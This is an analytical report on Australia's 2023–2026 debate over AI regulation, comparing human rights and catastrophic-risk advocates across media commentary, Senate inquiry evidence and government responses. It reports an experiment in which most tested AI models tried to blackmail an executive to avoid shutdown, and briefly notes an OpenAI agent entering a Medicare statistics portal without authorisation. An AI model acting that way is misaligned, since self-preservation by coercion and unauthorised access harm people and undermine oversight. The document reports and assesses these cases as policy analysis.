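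Bentley and Mirjalili disagreed mostly about what the question meant. Both thought the danger came from people, and Bentley concluded that the threat was not from AI. Mirjalili was less worried about AI taking over by itself, but still counted a war that people fought with AI as an existential risk from AI. Snoswell wrote that existential risks, if they were anywhere, were "in our decisions", which could fit either view. Bentley's reasoning would also imply that nuclear weapons pose no existential threat, since people also design, pay for and control them.

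Bentley used "existential threat" in another sense when she conceded that AI might "perhaps" be one because it was already transforming jobs, teaching and decisions in health care and the military. Her sense is closer to Lorraine Finlay's 2023 warning about truth and freedom than to the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction. If the editors had asked separately whether AI might destroy humanity by itself and whether people might use it to do so, the second question would probably have produced more agreement.

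The editors chose the five experts, and one different choice could have reversed the headline, so the three-out-of-five result doesn't measure expert opinion. Shafiabady cited surveys of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level outcome this century was about 5 per cent. Those surveys are a better guide to expert opinion, though not necessarily to the danger itself.

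The five were closer on policy than their answers suggest. Snoswell wanted oversight frameworks, Shafiabady wanted rigorous testing before release, and Mirjalili wanted mandatory human oversight of high-risk uses in defence. Coghlan was the most explicit about fearing that speculation about superintelligence would draw attention away from biased automated decisions, lost jobs and copyright infringement, as well as from climate change.

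### Broadcasts and essays, 2025 and 2026

The Minefield, an ABC radio programme about ethics, presented the sceptics' case at length in September 2025. Its guest was Karen Hao, an American journalist who had written a critical book about OpenAI. The programme notes for the episode, *The threat that AI poses to human life*, raise the question of whether the prospect of extinction is "a kind of decoy" that hides the exploitation of people and the natural world. They add that warnings of extinction may help companies argue that they need enormous sums to build powerful AI before an enemy does.

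Some company leaders do argue that way, so the suspicion is reasonable, but it does not fit everyone who gives the warning. The notes also mention a forthcoming book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title would be unlikely to help a company raise money.

The following year, Tom Sulston of the human rights group Digital Rights Watch took a more local approach, discussing the Albanese government's recent moves on AI regulation in a Green Left Radio interview on 24 July 2026. Green Left introduced the interview in *Digital Rights Watch on Albanese and AI* (2026) by asking whether the government was doing enough.

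Michael Noetel had asked much the same question that January from the catastrophic-risk side. He was criticising the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body that wanted AI-specific regulation to be a "last resort". In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reported that 94 per cent of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He compared this with forecasters' estimates of a 2 to 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. He estimated that AI was at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

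The image is vivid but misleading because the figure behind it spreads a possible future catastrophe evenly over many years. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times that is 600,000 deaths a year, or roughly five full airliners a day. AI is not killing people at anything like that rate, and on the lowest forecast there is a 98 per cent chance that no such catastrophe happens by 2100. Noetel pointed out that the forecasters had done well in rigorous prediction tournaments, which is a reason to take them seriously, but tournaments can't yet have tested predictions about the end of the century.

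Respondents to the new survey had to consider giving something up, which addressed the main weakness of the 2024 survey. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Half would refuse even a 1 per cent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These choices are hypothetical, though, and people may be less patient when the delay affects a medicine they need.

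Some of Noetel's findings would help a human rights advocate. Privacy was the most common reason people gave for not using AI, at 57 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for distrust of the companies that make it. A separate poll by the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, found that 64 per cent of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, up from 52 per cent in 2024 (*Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Respondents were not asked which risks they had in mind, so either group could cite the result.

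The fullest recent case for worrying about loss of control came from Chatonsky (2026), a company director who invests in Australian AI companies. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, written for the Ethics Centre, a Sydney charity, he argued that the world had built treaties, institutions and disclosure laws for climate change but almost nothing for AI, though both were civilisation-scale risks. He also argued that a powerful AI system could harm people without hating them, just as builders can destroy an ants' nest without hating the ants.

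Chatonsky's main evidence was an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers placed sixteen AI models in a simulated company, gave them access to its emails and threatened to shut them down. Most of the models tried to blackmail the executive responsible. This is good evidence that models can choose harmful means of protecting themselves, but the researchers designed the situation to test for that, so the result is little guide to how often it would happen in an ordinary office.

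Chatonsky thought governments should deal with both climate change and AI, whereas Coghlan feared that talk of superintelligence could draw attention from climate change. Chatonsky would treat climate change as certain and urgent, and AI as an uncertain risk that might prove worse. He proposed an international scientific panel modelled on the one for climate. The essay mentions lost jobs and malicious use, calling both real, but does not discuss bias, privacy or unfair decisions.

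### Toby Walsh

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW, is the clearest example of an academic who belongs to neither group. He argues loudly for regulation, mostly because of present harms, but he appeals less to recognised rights than to child safety, crime, copyright and the power of large companies. He also wants Australia to spend far more on developing AI.

His view of superintelligence has been fairly relaxed for years. In 2018 he published *2062*, a book named after the year by which he expected machines to match human intelligence. Walsh (2025), in *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity*, gave three reasons for not being greatly worried about what would follow:

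- Intelligence brings wisdom and humility.
- Humanity already lives with superintelligence, in the form of companies and other groups that know more than any individual.
- Competition keeps those groups in check, with help from regulation.

The first reason is weak, since plenty of clever people have been neither wise nor humble. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark in the same essay that intelligent people overrate intelligence. The other two depend on AI resembling a company, but a company is made up of people, who need food, sleep and a functioning society, and it cannot copy itself overnight.

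Walsh made an exception for agency, the ability to act in the world. He called it very irresponsible to give AI control over critical infrastructure or the ability to make harmful DNA. He then reassured readers that safeguards already stopped bad actors from ordering such DNA by mail, and that AI did not change this. He was too confident on both points, because DNA screening has gaps and AI may supply expertise.

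Walsh has since brought his dates forward. In *Will AI be the end of humanity?*, a later article for the British magazine Big Issue, he wrote that he might now rename his book *2042*. He repeated the same three reasons for not fearing superintelligence and told readers to worry instead about jobs, deepfakes and a bursting AI bubble.

On 25 February 2026, Walsh spoke at the National Press Club in Canberra, where politicians and public figures give televised speeches to journalists. His title offered a choice between doom and boom, but he told the audience it should have been "boom AND doom". According to UNSW's *'Dangerously unprepared'* (2026), he asked what made Australia so special that it could enjoy AI's benefits without the new laws other countries were introducing.

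The dire warnings in the speech were mostly about harms that had already happened. Walsh told the story of Adam Raine, an American 16-year-old who took his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and whose parents are suing OpenAI. The Guardian's *Signs of psychosis seen in Australian users' interactions with AI chatbots* (2026) reported that he cited OpenAI's own figures, in which 560,000 of 800 million weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 0.07 per cent of users, and the figures do not show how many were already ill. But Walsh's complaint was that companies design chatbots to agree with people and keep them talking because it is profitable.

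Walsh also attacked Meta over scam advertisements, and Google over search summaries that take readers away from news sites, although Google's charitable arm had helped to fund one of his projects. Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms* reported his claim that the government had ignored "almost all" of the advice he gave as a member of its temporary expert group. The ABC's *Australia at risk of 'supercharged' harm from unregulated AI, Toby Walsh warns* (Burgess, 2026) reported his complaint that technology companies had donated more to political parties at the last election than mining companies had.

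News.com.au made Walsh's speech sound more like a warning about extinction. In *‘We tried to warn you’*, Blair (2026) wrote that Australia was not equipped for the "existential questions" raised by artificial general intelligence, and that it had stopped paying attention to "the bigger existential threat". Those words were the reporter's, and the article quotes Walsh only on scams, chatbots, investment and a generation of young people "sacrificed for the profits of big tech". Someone who read only that article could easily have mistaken him for a catastrophic-risk advocate.

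Walsh wrote about extinction again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described warnings by Coxon and other Anthropic researchers as a sign that such fears were entering the mainstream. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Walsh ranked five scenarios roughly from least to most probable.

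The list began with the least probable scenario, the claim that humans cannot imagine what a superintelligence would do. The second was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. Walsh replied that the story confuses intelligence with power, because the machine would need planning permission and would face protests and court cases. This is a good answer if the machine works openly and obeys the law, but the people who fear superintelligence expect it to do neither. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarised the other three scenarios as engineered pandemics, nuclear miscalculation and social disruption through misinformation.

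Walsh therefore considered a pandemic, Good Ancestors' main concern, more likely than the stories about runaway machines. He still thought superintelligence was perhaps some distance away, but admitted that readers might be less optimistic because AI had recently solved one of the hardest known problems in mathematics. The article also appeared on the website of a human rights institute at his university, so at least one human rights body was willing to publish a discussion of extinction.

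### Who answered whom?

In the Australian media, the two groups seem to have mostly spoken separately rather than argued with each other. The closest they came to a direct exchange was in 2023, when Miller and Goldstein each spoke to a reporter but not to each other. Neither spoke for one of the main advocacy organisations. The five experts of 2025 wrote separate answers to an editor's question. There appears to have been no published debate between, for example, Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors and Edward Santow or Lorraine Finlay, although all three have been willing to talk to the media.

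Australian commentators were also responding largely to Americans. An American statement started the argument in 2023, an American author supplied the sceptical case on The Minefield, and American researchers prompted Walsh's five scenarios. Australians often reacted to the same foreign news at the same time, which can look like a local dispute even when they aren't replying to each other.

Politicians do not all fit into one group or the other either. AAP's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* previewed a 2026 speech by the Labor MP Andrew Leigh, who named rogue AI and an engineered pandemic as major risks to humanity. He suggested reducing pandemic risk through closer monitoring, tighter laboratory practices and better public health systems. Yet Leigh had been among the senior Labor figures who favoured light regulation of AI, so concern about extinction does not always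 lead to support for strict regulation.

The sharpest personal clash was between Walsh and Senator Jonathon Duniam, deputy chair of a parliamentary committee on AI. Walsh wrote in The Guardian on 7 October 2026 that the committee should have asked harder questions of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. When Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later, Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions beforehand (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*).

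Coghlan and Cohney came closer than most to addressing both groups. In their University of Melbourne article, they described an "AI Safety" camp worried about large-scale catastrophe and an "AI Ethics" camp concerned with more immediate issues such as social justice, and they urged readers to listen carefully to both. Coghlan is deputy director of the centre that Miller was helping to lead when he called the comparison with nuclear war ridiculous, so the tone there has softened. But they chose Anthropic to represent the safety camp and also put OpenAI's Sam Altman in it. Those examples are a poor guide to Australia, where the main catastrophic-risk group is a small charity that wants companies like Anthropic and OpenAI to be liable for the harm their models do.

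## What did each side tell the inquiries of 2023 and 2024, and who was heard?

The federal consultation of 2023 and the Senate inquiry of 2024 put the same questions to both groups, so their answers are easier to compare than their comments in the media. The human rights advocates' concerns shaped more of the Senate committee's recommendations. The catastrophic-risk advocates got a short passage in its report and the support of one senator. Yet the government later funded the institute the catastrophic-risk advocates had asked for, and did not adopt the AI law the committee had recommended.

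### The consultation of 2023

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened its consultation on 1 June 2023 and received 510 submissions, 447 of them public. The Human Rights Commission and the Human Technology Institute left catastrophic risk out of their submissions. Good Ancestors asked the government to acknowledge it, and Digital Rights Watch asked the government to set it aside.

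Floreani (2023), in *Submission*, summarised the group's position: "We must not be distracted by far-future hypothetical scenarios." The group thought attention was better placed on the harm AI was already causing than on "so-called existential threats". It also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. It opposed voluntary codes because it did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. It also wanted to ban facial recognition that searches for one face among many.

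Electronic Frontiers Australia, a membership organisation that has campaigned for human rights online since 1994, criticised the government's plan to sort AI systems by risk. It argued that nobody can assess the risk of a new technology without a record of past failures. "Guesses are not evidence," it wrote on 13 August. That objection could also apply to the catastrophic-risk advocates, whose probabilities are largely guesses.

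The group concluded from this that people who want to deploy a new technology should have to show that it is valuable and safe, and that automating a process with no safety record would be reckless. Good Ancestors wanted much the same burden of proof for developers of frontier models. Electronic Frontiers Australia suggested small, tightly controlled trials with published results. These would suit a new welfare system better than a general-purpose model, which people can put to uses that weren't tested in the trial.

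Electronic Frontiers Australia also thought Australia probably needed no technology-specific legislation. Robodebt had involved no AI, so a law limited to AI would not have covered it. The group wanted the government to enforce existing laws, strengthen the Privacy Act and let people sue, because regulators could not afford to pursue every violation. It also wanted people harmed by government systems to receive exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer as well as compensating the victim. But the group also wanted bans on social scoring and some biometric surveillance, which would presumably need new legislation.

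Reset.Tech Australia, a policy group that works on digital threats to democracy, focused on the power of companies that hold huge amounts of data. Its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) has the best evidence in these submissions against letting industry write its own rules. When technology companies drafted online safety codes for Australia, the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator, sent the drafts back for improvement. She accepted six on the second attempt and rejected two. Only eight platforms had joined a voluntary code on disinformation, and Telegram was not one of them.

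Reset.Tech also came closer to the catastrophic-risk advocates than its main subject would suggest. It wanted Australia to adopt the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a serious risk before it has proof. As part of this, it asked for "viable termination obligations", meaning a duty to shut a system down once people could no longer effectively control it. The submission did not mention extinction or give an example of such a system. It also left out the hardest part, which is that a developer can meet this duty only if it has already built a reliable way to stop the system.

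The Gradient Institute dealt with both kinds of risk most fully. It said the discussion paper had failed to match controls to the risks of particular applications or to acknowledge the new dangers to public safety from frontier models. It therefore proposed two sets of rules. Existing regulators would handle risks from particular applications under existing laws, with guidance and amendments where necessary. For frontier models, Australia would invest in standards, champion international agreements and apply them at home.

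The Gradient Institute proposed a new government body that would assist existing regulators, advise the government, and write and possibly enforce the rules for frontier models. The first two jobs resemble those of the AI Commissioner that the Human Rights Commission wanted, but that office would have had no enforcement powers. The proposal is sensible because it regulates each danger where it arises, whether in the use of a bail tool or in the abilities of a model that could help design a pathogen. A small body that was short of staff might still have to choose between the two kinds of danger, so they could continue to compete for attention within it.

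### The interim response of January 2024

The government published its interim response in January 2024, and *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the Senate committee's final report, later quoted much of it. The government accepted that existing law did not sufficiently address the risks of AI, and it named both frontier models and high-risk applications. It also accepted that the law did too little to prevent harm, and that the speed and scale of AI could make some harms irreversible. Human rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates had both argued for earlier action, though for different reasons.

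The government also promised to act consistently with the Bletchley Declaration, which it had signed two months earlier. It said this meant addressing "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI" as well as near-term risks to individuals, institutions and the most vulnerable. Catastrophic risk, which was absent from the discussion paper, had become official policy in about seven months. The declaration probably influenced this more than the submissions did, since the government referred to it in the same passage.

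In its narrower practical work, the government would first consider binding safeguards for AI in "legitimate, but high-risk settings", and in February it appointed a temporary expert group to advise on them. Hospitals, banks and employers are legitimate settings, so this focus suited the human rights advocates. It was less suited to addressing deliberate misuse, because it left out settings such as a terrorist's laboratory.

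### The state inquiries

Parliamentary committees in New South Wales and South Australia also held inquiries into AI. In New South Wales, where Good Ancestors had asked for limits on unproven frontier models, an upper house committee held its second hearing on 11 March 2024, according to NSW Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2024). It reported on 25 July. The committee recommended, among other things, that the state press the federal government to better protect creative workers' copyright, according to the Copyright Agency's *NSW Parliamentary report on Artificial intelligence in New South Wales* (2024). States run police forces, schools and hospitals, where human rights advocates worry about automated decisions. But copyright, privacy law for business and the import of synthetic DNA are mostly federal matters, so both groups had more to gain from the Senate.

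### What the Senate asked, and what it received

In March 2024, the Senate gave its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence seven terms of reference. The one on risk covers the harm that adopting AI might do, "including bias, discrimination and error", according to the Australian Senate's *Introduction and background* (2024). Others cover threats to democracy and effects on the environment. None mentions catastrophe, pandemics or frontier models. The word "including" allowed for other risks, but the catastrophic-risk advocates had to raise theirs themselves. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party chaired the committee, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was his deputy, according to the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

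The Australian Senate's *Submissions and additional information* lists 245 public submitters, including both groups. The human rights advocates included the Human Rights Commission, Edward Santow of the Human Technology Institute, Digital Rights Watch, the Human Rights Law Centre and Human Rights Watch. The catastrophic-risk advocates included Good Ancestors, Australians for AI Safety, the Existential Risk Observatory and individual campaigners such as Yanni Kyriacos. Unions, artists, universities, government departments and most of the large AI companies also made submissions.

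The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Adopting AI in Australia*, dated 15 May 2024, has six recommendations, down from 47 the previous year. The Commission asked the government to strengthen existing laws, then pass AI-specific legislation if gaps remained. It also asked for an AI Commissioner, a human rights-centred approach, measures against AI-generated disinformation and foreign interference, independent research on that interference, and work with business on AI's effect on the climate.

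The Commission again left out catastrophic risk, perhaps only because its sections on bias, disinformation and the environment followed the terms of reference fairly closely. It was willing to rely on forecasts, though, and cited the World Economic Forum's judgement that misinformation and disinformation would be the most severe global risk of the next two years. That forecast now looks too pessimistic about AI and elections. The committee delayed its report to see whether AI would affect the American election of November 2024, and concluded that it had made no significant difference. A taskforce later found that AI had not interfered with the running of Australia's 2025 election. Human rights advocates also find forecasting difficult, but a wrong forecast about elections doesn't weaken the Commission's evidence on bias.

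Digital Rights Watch's submission, two days later, repeated its 2023 warning in stronger terms, referring to "longtermist hype". The support for this claim about how public attention works is thin. The footnotes cite two magazine articles, one about the ideology of technology leaders and one arguing that Silicon Valley, not AI, poses the existential risk.

Digital Rights Watch's evidence of present harm was much better. In one case, New York police ran a suspect's picture through their facial recognition system and got no useful match. They thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they submitted a photograph of Harrelson instead and arrested one of the people it matched. Digital Rights Watch accepted that discrimination and consumer law already covered many harms like this, but argued that such laws achieve little when people can't discover the harm or trace it to a particular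 company or agency. It therefore wanted a new regulator that could fine companies, ban systems and order developers to retrain them. It also wanted a right to redress for unfair treatment by an AI system, even if the harm was hard to quantify.

Two of Digital Rights Watch's criticisms of European Union law would suit a catastrophic-risk advocate. The group objected that the law did not class generative models as high-risk, although people could use them in very harmful ways, and that it exempted national security, where governments might build some of the most dangerous systems. So the group wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models but rejected one of the main reasons other people gave for them.

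Among the catastrophic-risk advocates, more than 40 Australian AI experts made a joint submission through Australians for AI Safety, asking for a national AI Safety Institute. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* describes a second, more detailed submission on misuse and loss of control. The charity proposed in that submission that an institute evaluate advanced AI systems, promote research into their safety and work with similar bodies overseas. It also again asked for synthetic DNA to be screened.

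The advocates asked at a good time. In May 2024 Australia had joined an international commitment in Seoul to "create or expand" AI safety institutes, and several other countries were already building them. Senators could therefore support the proposal as a way to meet that commitment, whether or not they believed the advocates' forecasts.

### The hearings

The committee held six days of hearings between May and September 2024. Lorraine Finlay gave evidence for the Human Rights Commission in Canberra on the first day, 20 May. She said that discrimination law already applied to new technology and that "the general principles don't change". She said the government should use and adapt existing laws where it could, then regulate to address any gaps or new problems that AI had created. This was also the Commission's written position, which was more cautious than Digital Rights Watch's.

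A witness whom the Senate lists only as Professor Davis, presumably Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute, appeared in Sydney the next day. Senator David Pocock, an independent, asked him to follow up on the cost of sovereign foundation models, general-purpose models that Australia would build for itself. Bill Simpson-Young, the Gradient Institute's chief executive, gave 45 minutes of evidence that month, according to the institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024).

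Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors appeared on 16 August with Soroush Pour, whose company, Harmony Intelligence, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Finlay had testified almost three months earlier, so the two sides' best-known witnesses did not appear on the same day. The committee did not quote a witness from either side responding to the other in its chapter on regulation.

Pour warned that the next generation of models "could pose grave risks to public safety". He and Sadler also made an economic case, which suited an inquiry into adopting AI. Sadler argued that the government would not achieve its economic ambitions for AI unless it convinced Australians that it was working to make the technology safe. Pour thought an institute would help create an export industry. His own company might have benefited from that, but this doesn't make him wrong about the risks.

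Microsoft supported Australians for AI Safety, at least about the institute. The campaign's press release on the hearing, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, quotes Lee Hickin of Microsoft saying that Australian businesses would gain from representation in the international network of institutes. Digital Rights Watch would have had reason to be wary of this support, because an institute that tests and researches but does not regulate would place little burden on Microsoft. The campaign also reported that when Pocock heard what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes, he said, "That seems very doable to me".

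Good Ancestors and Harmony Intelligence supplied five sets of written answers to follow-up questions from Senators Sheldon, Pocock and Shoebridge, whose interest went beyond the witnesses' main subject. One set covered the funding and structure of an institute. The others covered workplaces, deepfakes, how to engage the government on AI safety policy, and how the Canadian and European AI laws would apply in Australia. The Senate lists no such answers from the Human Rights Commission. Follow-up questions don't measure influence, because they show only that a senator wanted more information, but the committee clearly took Good Ancestors, a small charity, seriously.

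### Whose evidence the committee cited

The committee's chapter on regulation goes through the risks of AI one by one. The main sources on each were as follows.

| Risk | Whose evidence the committee cited |
|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Academics, the Department of Home Affairs, the government's 2023 discussion paper |
| Lack of transparency | The Law Council, the Tech Council, Stanford University researchers |
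| Privacy | The Attorney-General's Department, Home Affairs, Accenture, Digital Rights Watch, large technology companies |
| Deepfakes and threats to democracy | The Law Council, RMIT University researchers, Home Affairs |
| Catastrophic risks of frontier models | The Future of Life Institute, the Bletchley Declaration, Good Ancestors |

The main human rights organisations barely appear in the discussion of the harms they work on. The committee cited Digital Rights Watch once, for a seven-word phrase about the misuse of personal information. It quoted Finlay once, on existing laws, and did not cite Santow's submission in the chapter. The committee did not necessarily ignore their concerns, since by 2024 lawyers, academics and government departments were making the same points about bias and privacy, and it could quote them instead.

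Good Ancestors, by contrast, was the only submitter the committee cited in its passage on catastrophic risk. The passage is four paragraphs long and mostly describes what Australia agreed to at Bletchley. It opens with the Future of Life Institute's definition of frontier models, which includes systems that might evade human control, but the committee's conclusions mention only the ability to design chemical weapons and the need to stop people using AI for "problematic and catastrophic purposes". The committee accepted the argument about misuse, which has better evidence, and reached no conclusion about loss of control.

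The chapter's text does not mention human extinction. The word "existential" appears only in a quotation from the Law Council, which used it for concerns about "what it means to be human". The distraction argument is also missing. The committee discussed both kinds of risk without endorsing, rejecting or testing the warning from Digital Rights Watch.

### Whom the 13 recommendations answered

| Recommendation | Subject | Whose requests it came closest to |
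|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new economy-wide law for high-risk AI | The Human Rights Law Centre and others who wanted a law like the European Union's |
| 2 | A definition of high-risk AI based on principles, with examples | The Law Council and the Tech Council |
| 3 | General-purpose models to count as high-risk | Digital Rights Watch and, in part, Good Ancestors |
| 4 | Australian AI capability | Researchers and technology companies |
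| 5–7 | AI at work | Unions |
| 8–10 | Creative workers and copyright | Artists, writers and publishers |
| 11–12 | Automated decision-making | Human rights advocates |
| 13 | Sustainable AI infrastructure | The Human Rights Commission, in part, and others concerned about the environment |

Human rights advocates did better than catastrophic-risk advocates, though unions and creative workers did at least as well as either. The committee made 13 recommendations, but none was for an AI Safety Institute, DNA screening or an AI Commissioner. It did note that several participants had supported a body such as a safety institute. One it cited was a national research centre on automated decision-making, so the idea had supporters outside the catastrophic-risk groups.

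Both groups could welcome the third recommendation, which would class every general-purpose model as high-risk. This is close to Good Ancestors' long-standing argument that a model can be dangerous whatever its users intend. But the committee's reasons were mostly objections to the companies' secrecy, market power, use of copyrighted and personal material, and behaviour as witnesses.

The senators had spent a lot of time on training data. They asked Google which of 28 of its products had supplied user data to train its AI. Google replied that it trained its models on publicly available data and referred them to its privacy policy. Meta confirmed that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but would not say whether these included parents' photographs of their children. Anger at answers like these seems to have contributed more to the recommendation than fear of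 a pandemic. That motive affects what a regulator would look for, since a developer could open its training data to inspection without anyone checking whether its model could help design a pathogen.

Senators McGrath and Reynolds, of the opposition Coalition, dissented. In *Dissenting report from Senator the Hon James McGrath*, they called the governance of AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges. They wanted to protect cyber security, national security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offers.

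Pocock supported all the chair's recommendations but wanted some to go further. Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, quoted Sadler's argument for a separate institute that could concentrate on the risks of frontier models. Sadler had praised the National AI Centre, the government body that helps businesses adopt AI, but said that promoting adoption was a "competing requirement with safety". Pocock recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. He also asked for mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period and a ban on AI in election material, so his recommendations covered present harms as well as catastrophic risk.

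### The government's response of April 2026

The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April, 16 months after the committee reported. It grouped its answers by theme, which made it hard to tell which recommendations it accepted. It effectively rejected the committee's first recommendation, saying that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI and making no commitment to a new economy-wide law. It also did not commit to treating general-purpose models as high-risk.

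Senator Pocock's recommendation, made in additional comments, came closer to government policy than the committee's main recommendation. The government had provided $29.8 million over four years for an AI Safety Institute, and $7.9 million a year after that. The institute would monitor and test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, but it would not be a regulator. An institute was much easier to agree to because it required no legislation and put no new duties on business.

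Human rights advocates got some progress on automated decisions. Almost three years after the Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a legal framework for their use in government services, the Attorney-General's Department was still developing one. It would be technology-neutral, as the Human Technology Institute preferred. The firmest commitment, already law, requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act to explain in their privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, what kinds of significant decisions they have substantially automated and what personal information they use to make them. This may help someone who suspects that software rejected their application, but only if they read the policy, and the committee had cited a study which found that reading every privacy policy an average Australian encounters would take 46 hours a month.

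The response also disappointed people worried about catastrophe. Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, had made a short submission to the Senate inquiry. His *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* welcomed the institute but said it was too small and too slow to be set up. He wrote that the government had ignored the two most important risks, misuse of highly capable models and loss of control. He pointed out that a reply to a report on adopting nuclear energy would certainly discuss physical safety.

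Jay was right that the government did not discuss loss of control. He was less fair about misuse. The Department of Home Affairs expected AI to "almost certainly amplify and reshape" existing national security risks, and it was coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI. But the response gave no detail about the group's work and did not mention DNA screening. Jay thought AI might begin to evade human control within two to five years. Eleven weeks after the government tabled its response, OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal without authorisation. The incident fell far short of the loss of control he feared, but it supported his complaint that the government was moving too slowly.

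## Did the two sides want the same AI Act?

Both groups wanted binding duties for AI, but the human rights advocates were mainly thinking of organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, and the catastrophic-risk advocates of the few companies that build frontier models. The difference is clearest in a consultation of September and October 2024, when the government asked everyone to comment on the same ten duties, definition of high risk and three kinds of law.

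### The guardrails paper

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the proposals in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which has the same title as the 2023 discussion paper. The department used evidence from both groups, citing the Human Rights Commission on biased recruitment software and the University of Queensland survey by Michael Noetel and his colleagues on what the public expects of government. It accepted that AI had the potential for "catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation". It also discussed loss of control, but thought its likelihood and severity were still unclear.

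Under the proposals, an organisation that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have to:

1. publish who is accountable for the system and how it will comply with the rules;
2. identify risks and reduce them;
3. secure the system, and check the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure a person can understand it, oversee it and step in;
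6. tell people when AI helps to make a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI has generated content;
7. give people affected a way to complain or challenge the result;
8. share information about the system with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. assess whether it has complied, and certify this before release.

A developer builds, trains or adapts a model, and a deployer uses one to provide a product or service. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources divided the work between them according to who could address each risk. For example, the developer of a recruitment tool would test it, while the employer who bought it would handle complaints.

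A system could count as high-risk because of how it is used. The company would consider possible harm to people's rights, their health and safety, their legal position, particular groups, and society as a whole, and then how severe and widespread that harm might be. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not.

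A system could also count as high-risk because it was a general-purpose model, whatever its developer intended. Officials reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. This is close to the catastrophic-risk advocates' argument from irreversibility. The proposal was unclear about which models it covered. It first limited the category to advanced, highly capable models, but then proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. Respondents could also suggest a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This would be simple to check but would not measure how dangerous the model was.

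The government offered three ways to turn the duties into law:

- Option 1 would amend existing laws one sector at a time. Duties that apply before a product goes on sale would be possible only where the sector's law already allowed them, as the law on medicines does.
- Option 2 would define the duties once, in a framework law. They would take effect only after Parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would enforce them.
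- Option 3 was an Australian AI Act with duties enforceable in their own right and an independent regulator. Companies already under equivalent rules, such as makers of medical devices, could be exempt.

The choice matters more for frontier models than for hiring. Parliament can amend the discrimination and workplace laws that already cover employers, but frontier model development is not a regulated industry. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources warned that Option 2 might not reach developers, because many existing laws apply only to businesses that use AI. Option 1 would have much the same weakness. The catastrophic-risk advocates therefore had the stronger reason to want Option 3.

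### The three submissions

*Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (Farthing, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is the Human Technology Institute's response. Edward Santow, who co-wrote it, was also on the temporary expert group advising the government on high-risk AI. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) is much shorter and makes eight recommendations. Good Ancestors' *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of its own submission, does not choose between the legal options, so the last column of this table also draws on positions the charity took in 2023 and 2025.

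| | Human Technology Institute | Human Rights Commission | Good Ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal option | Option 2 or 3; if 3, closer to Canada's draft law than to the European Act | Option 3, without delaying urgent reforms to other laws | Supported the "broad direction"; its campaign asked for an AI Act in 2025 |
| Definition of high risk | Several factors weighed together, based on international human rights law | Principles, plus an open-ended list that includes hiring, promotion and dismissal | Compared the European and Canadian definitions |
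| General-purpose models | No settled view | Not mentioned | "Meaningful obligations" on developers of frontier systems |
| Developers and deployers | Reasonable steps to comply, plus new duties to consult people and plan for retiring a system | Both must consider human rights and justify limiting them | No single set of duties for every model and company |
| Regulator | One regulator, several existing ones or an industry ombudsman | An independent AI Commissioner | Asked separately for an AI Safety Institute, to test models |
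| Remedies for individuals | Presumed liability, and a right to use a breach to support another claim | Information that people can understand and use | Liability for developers (2023) |

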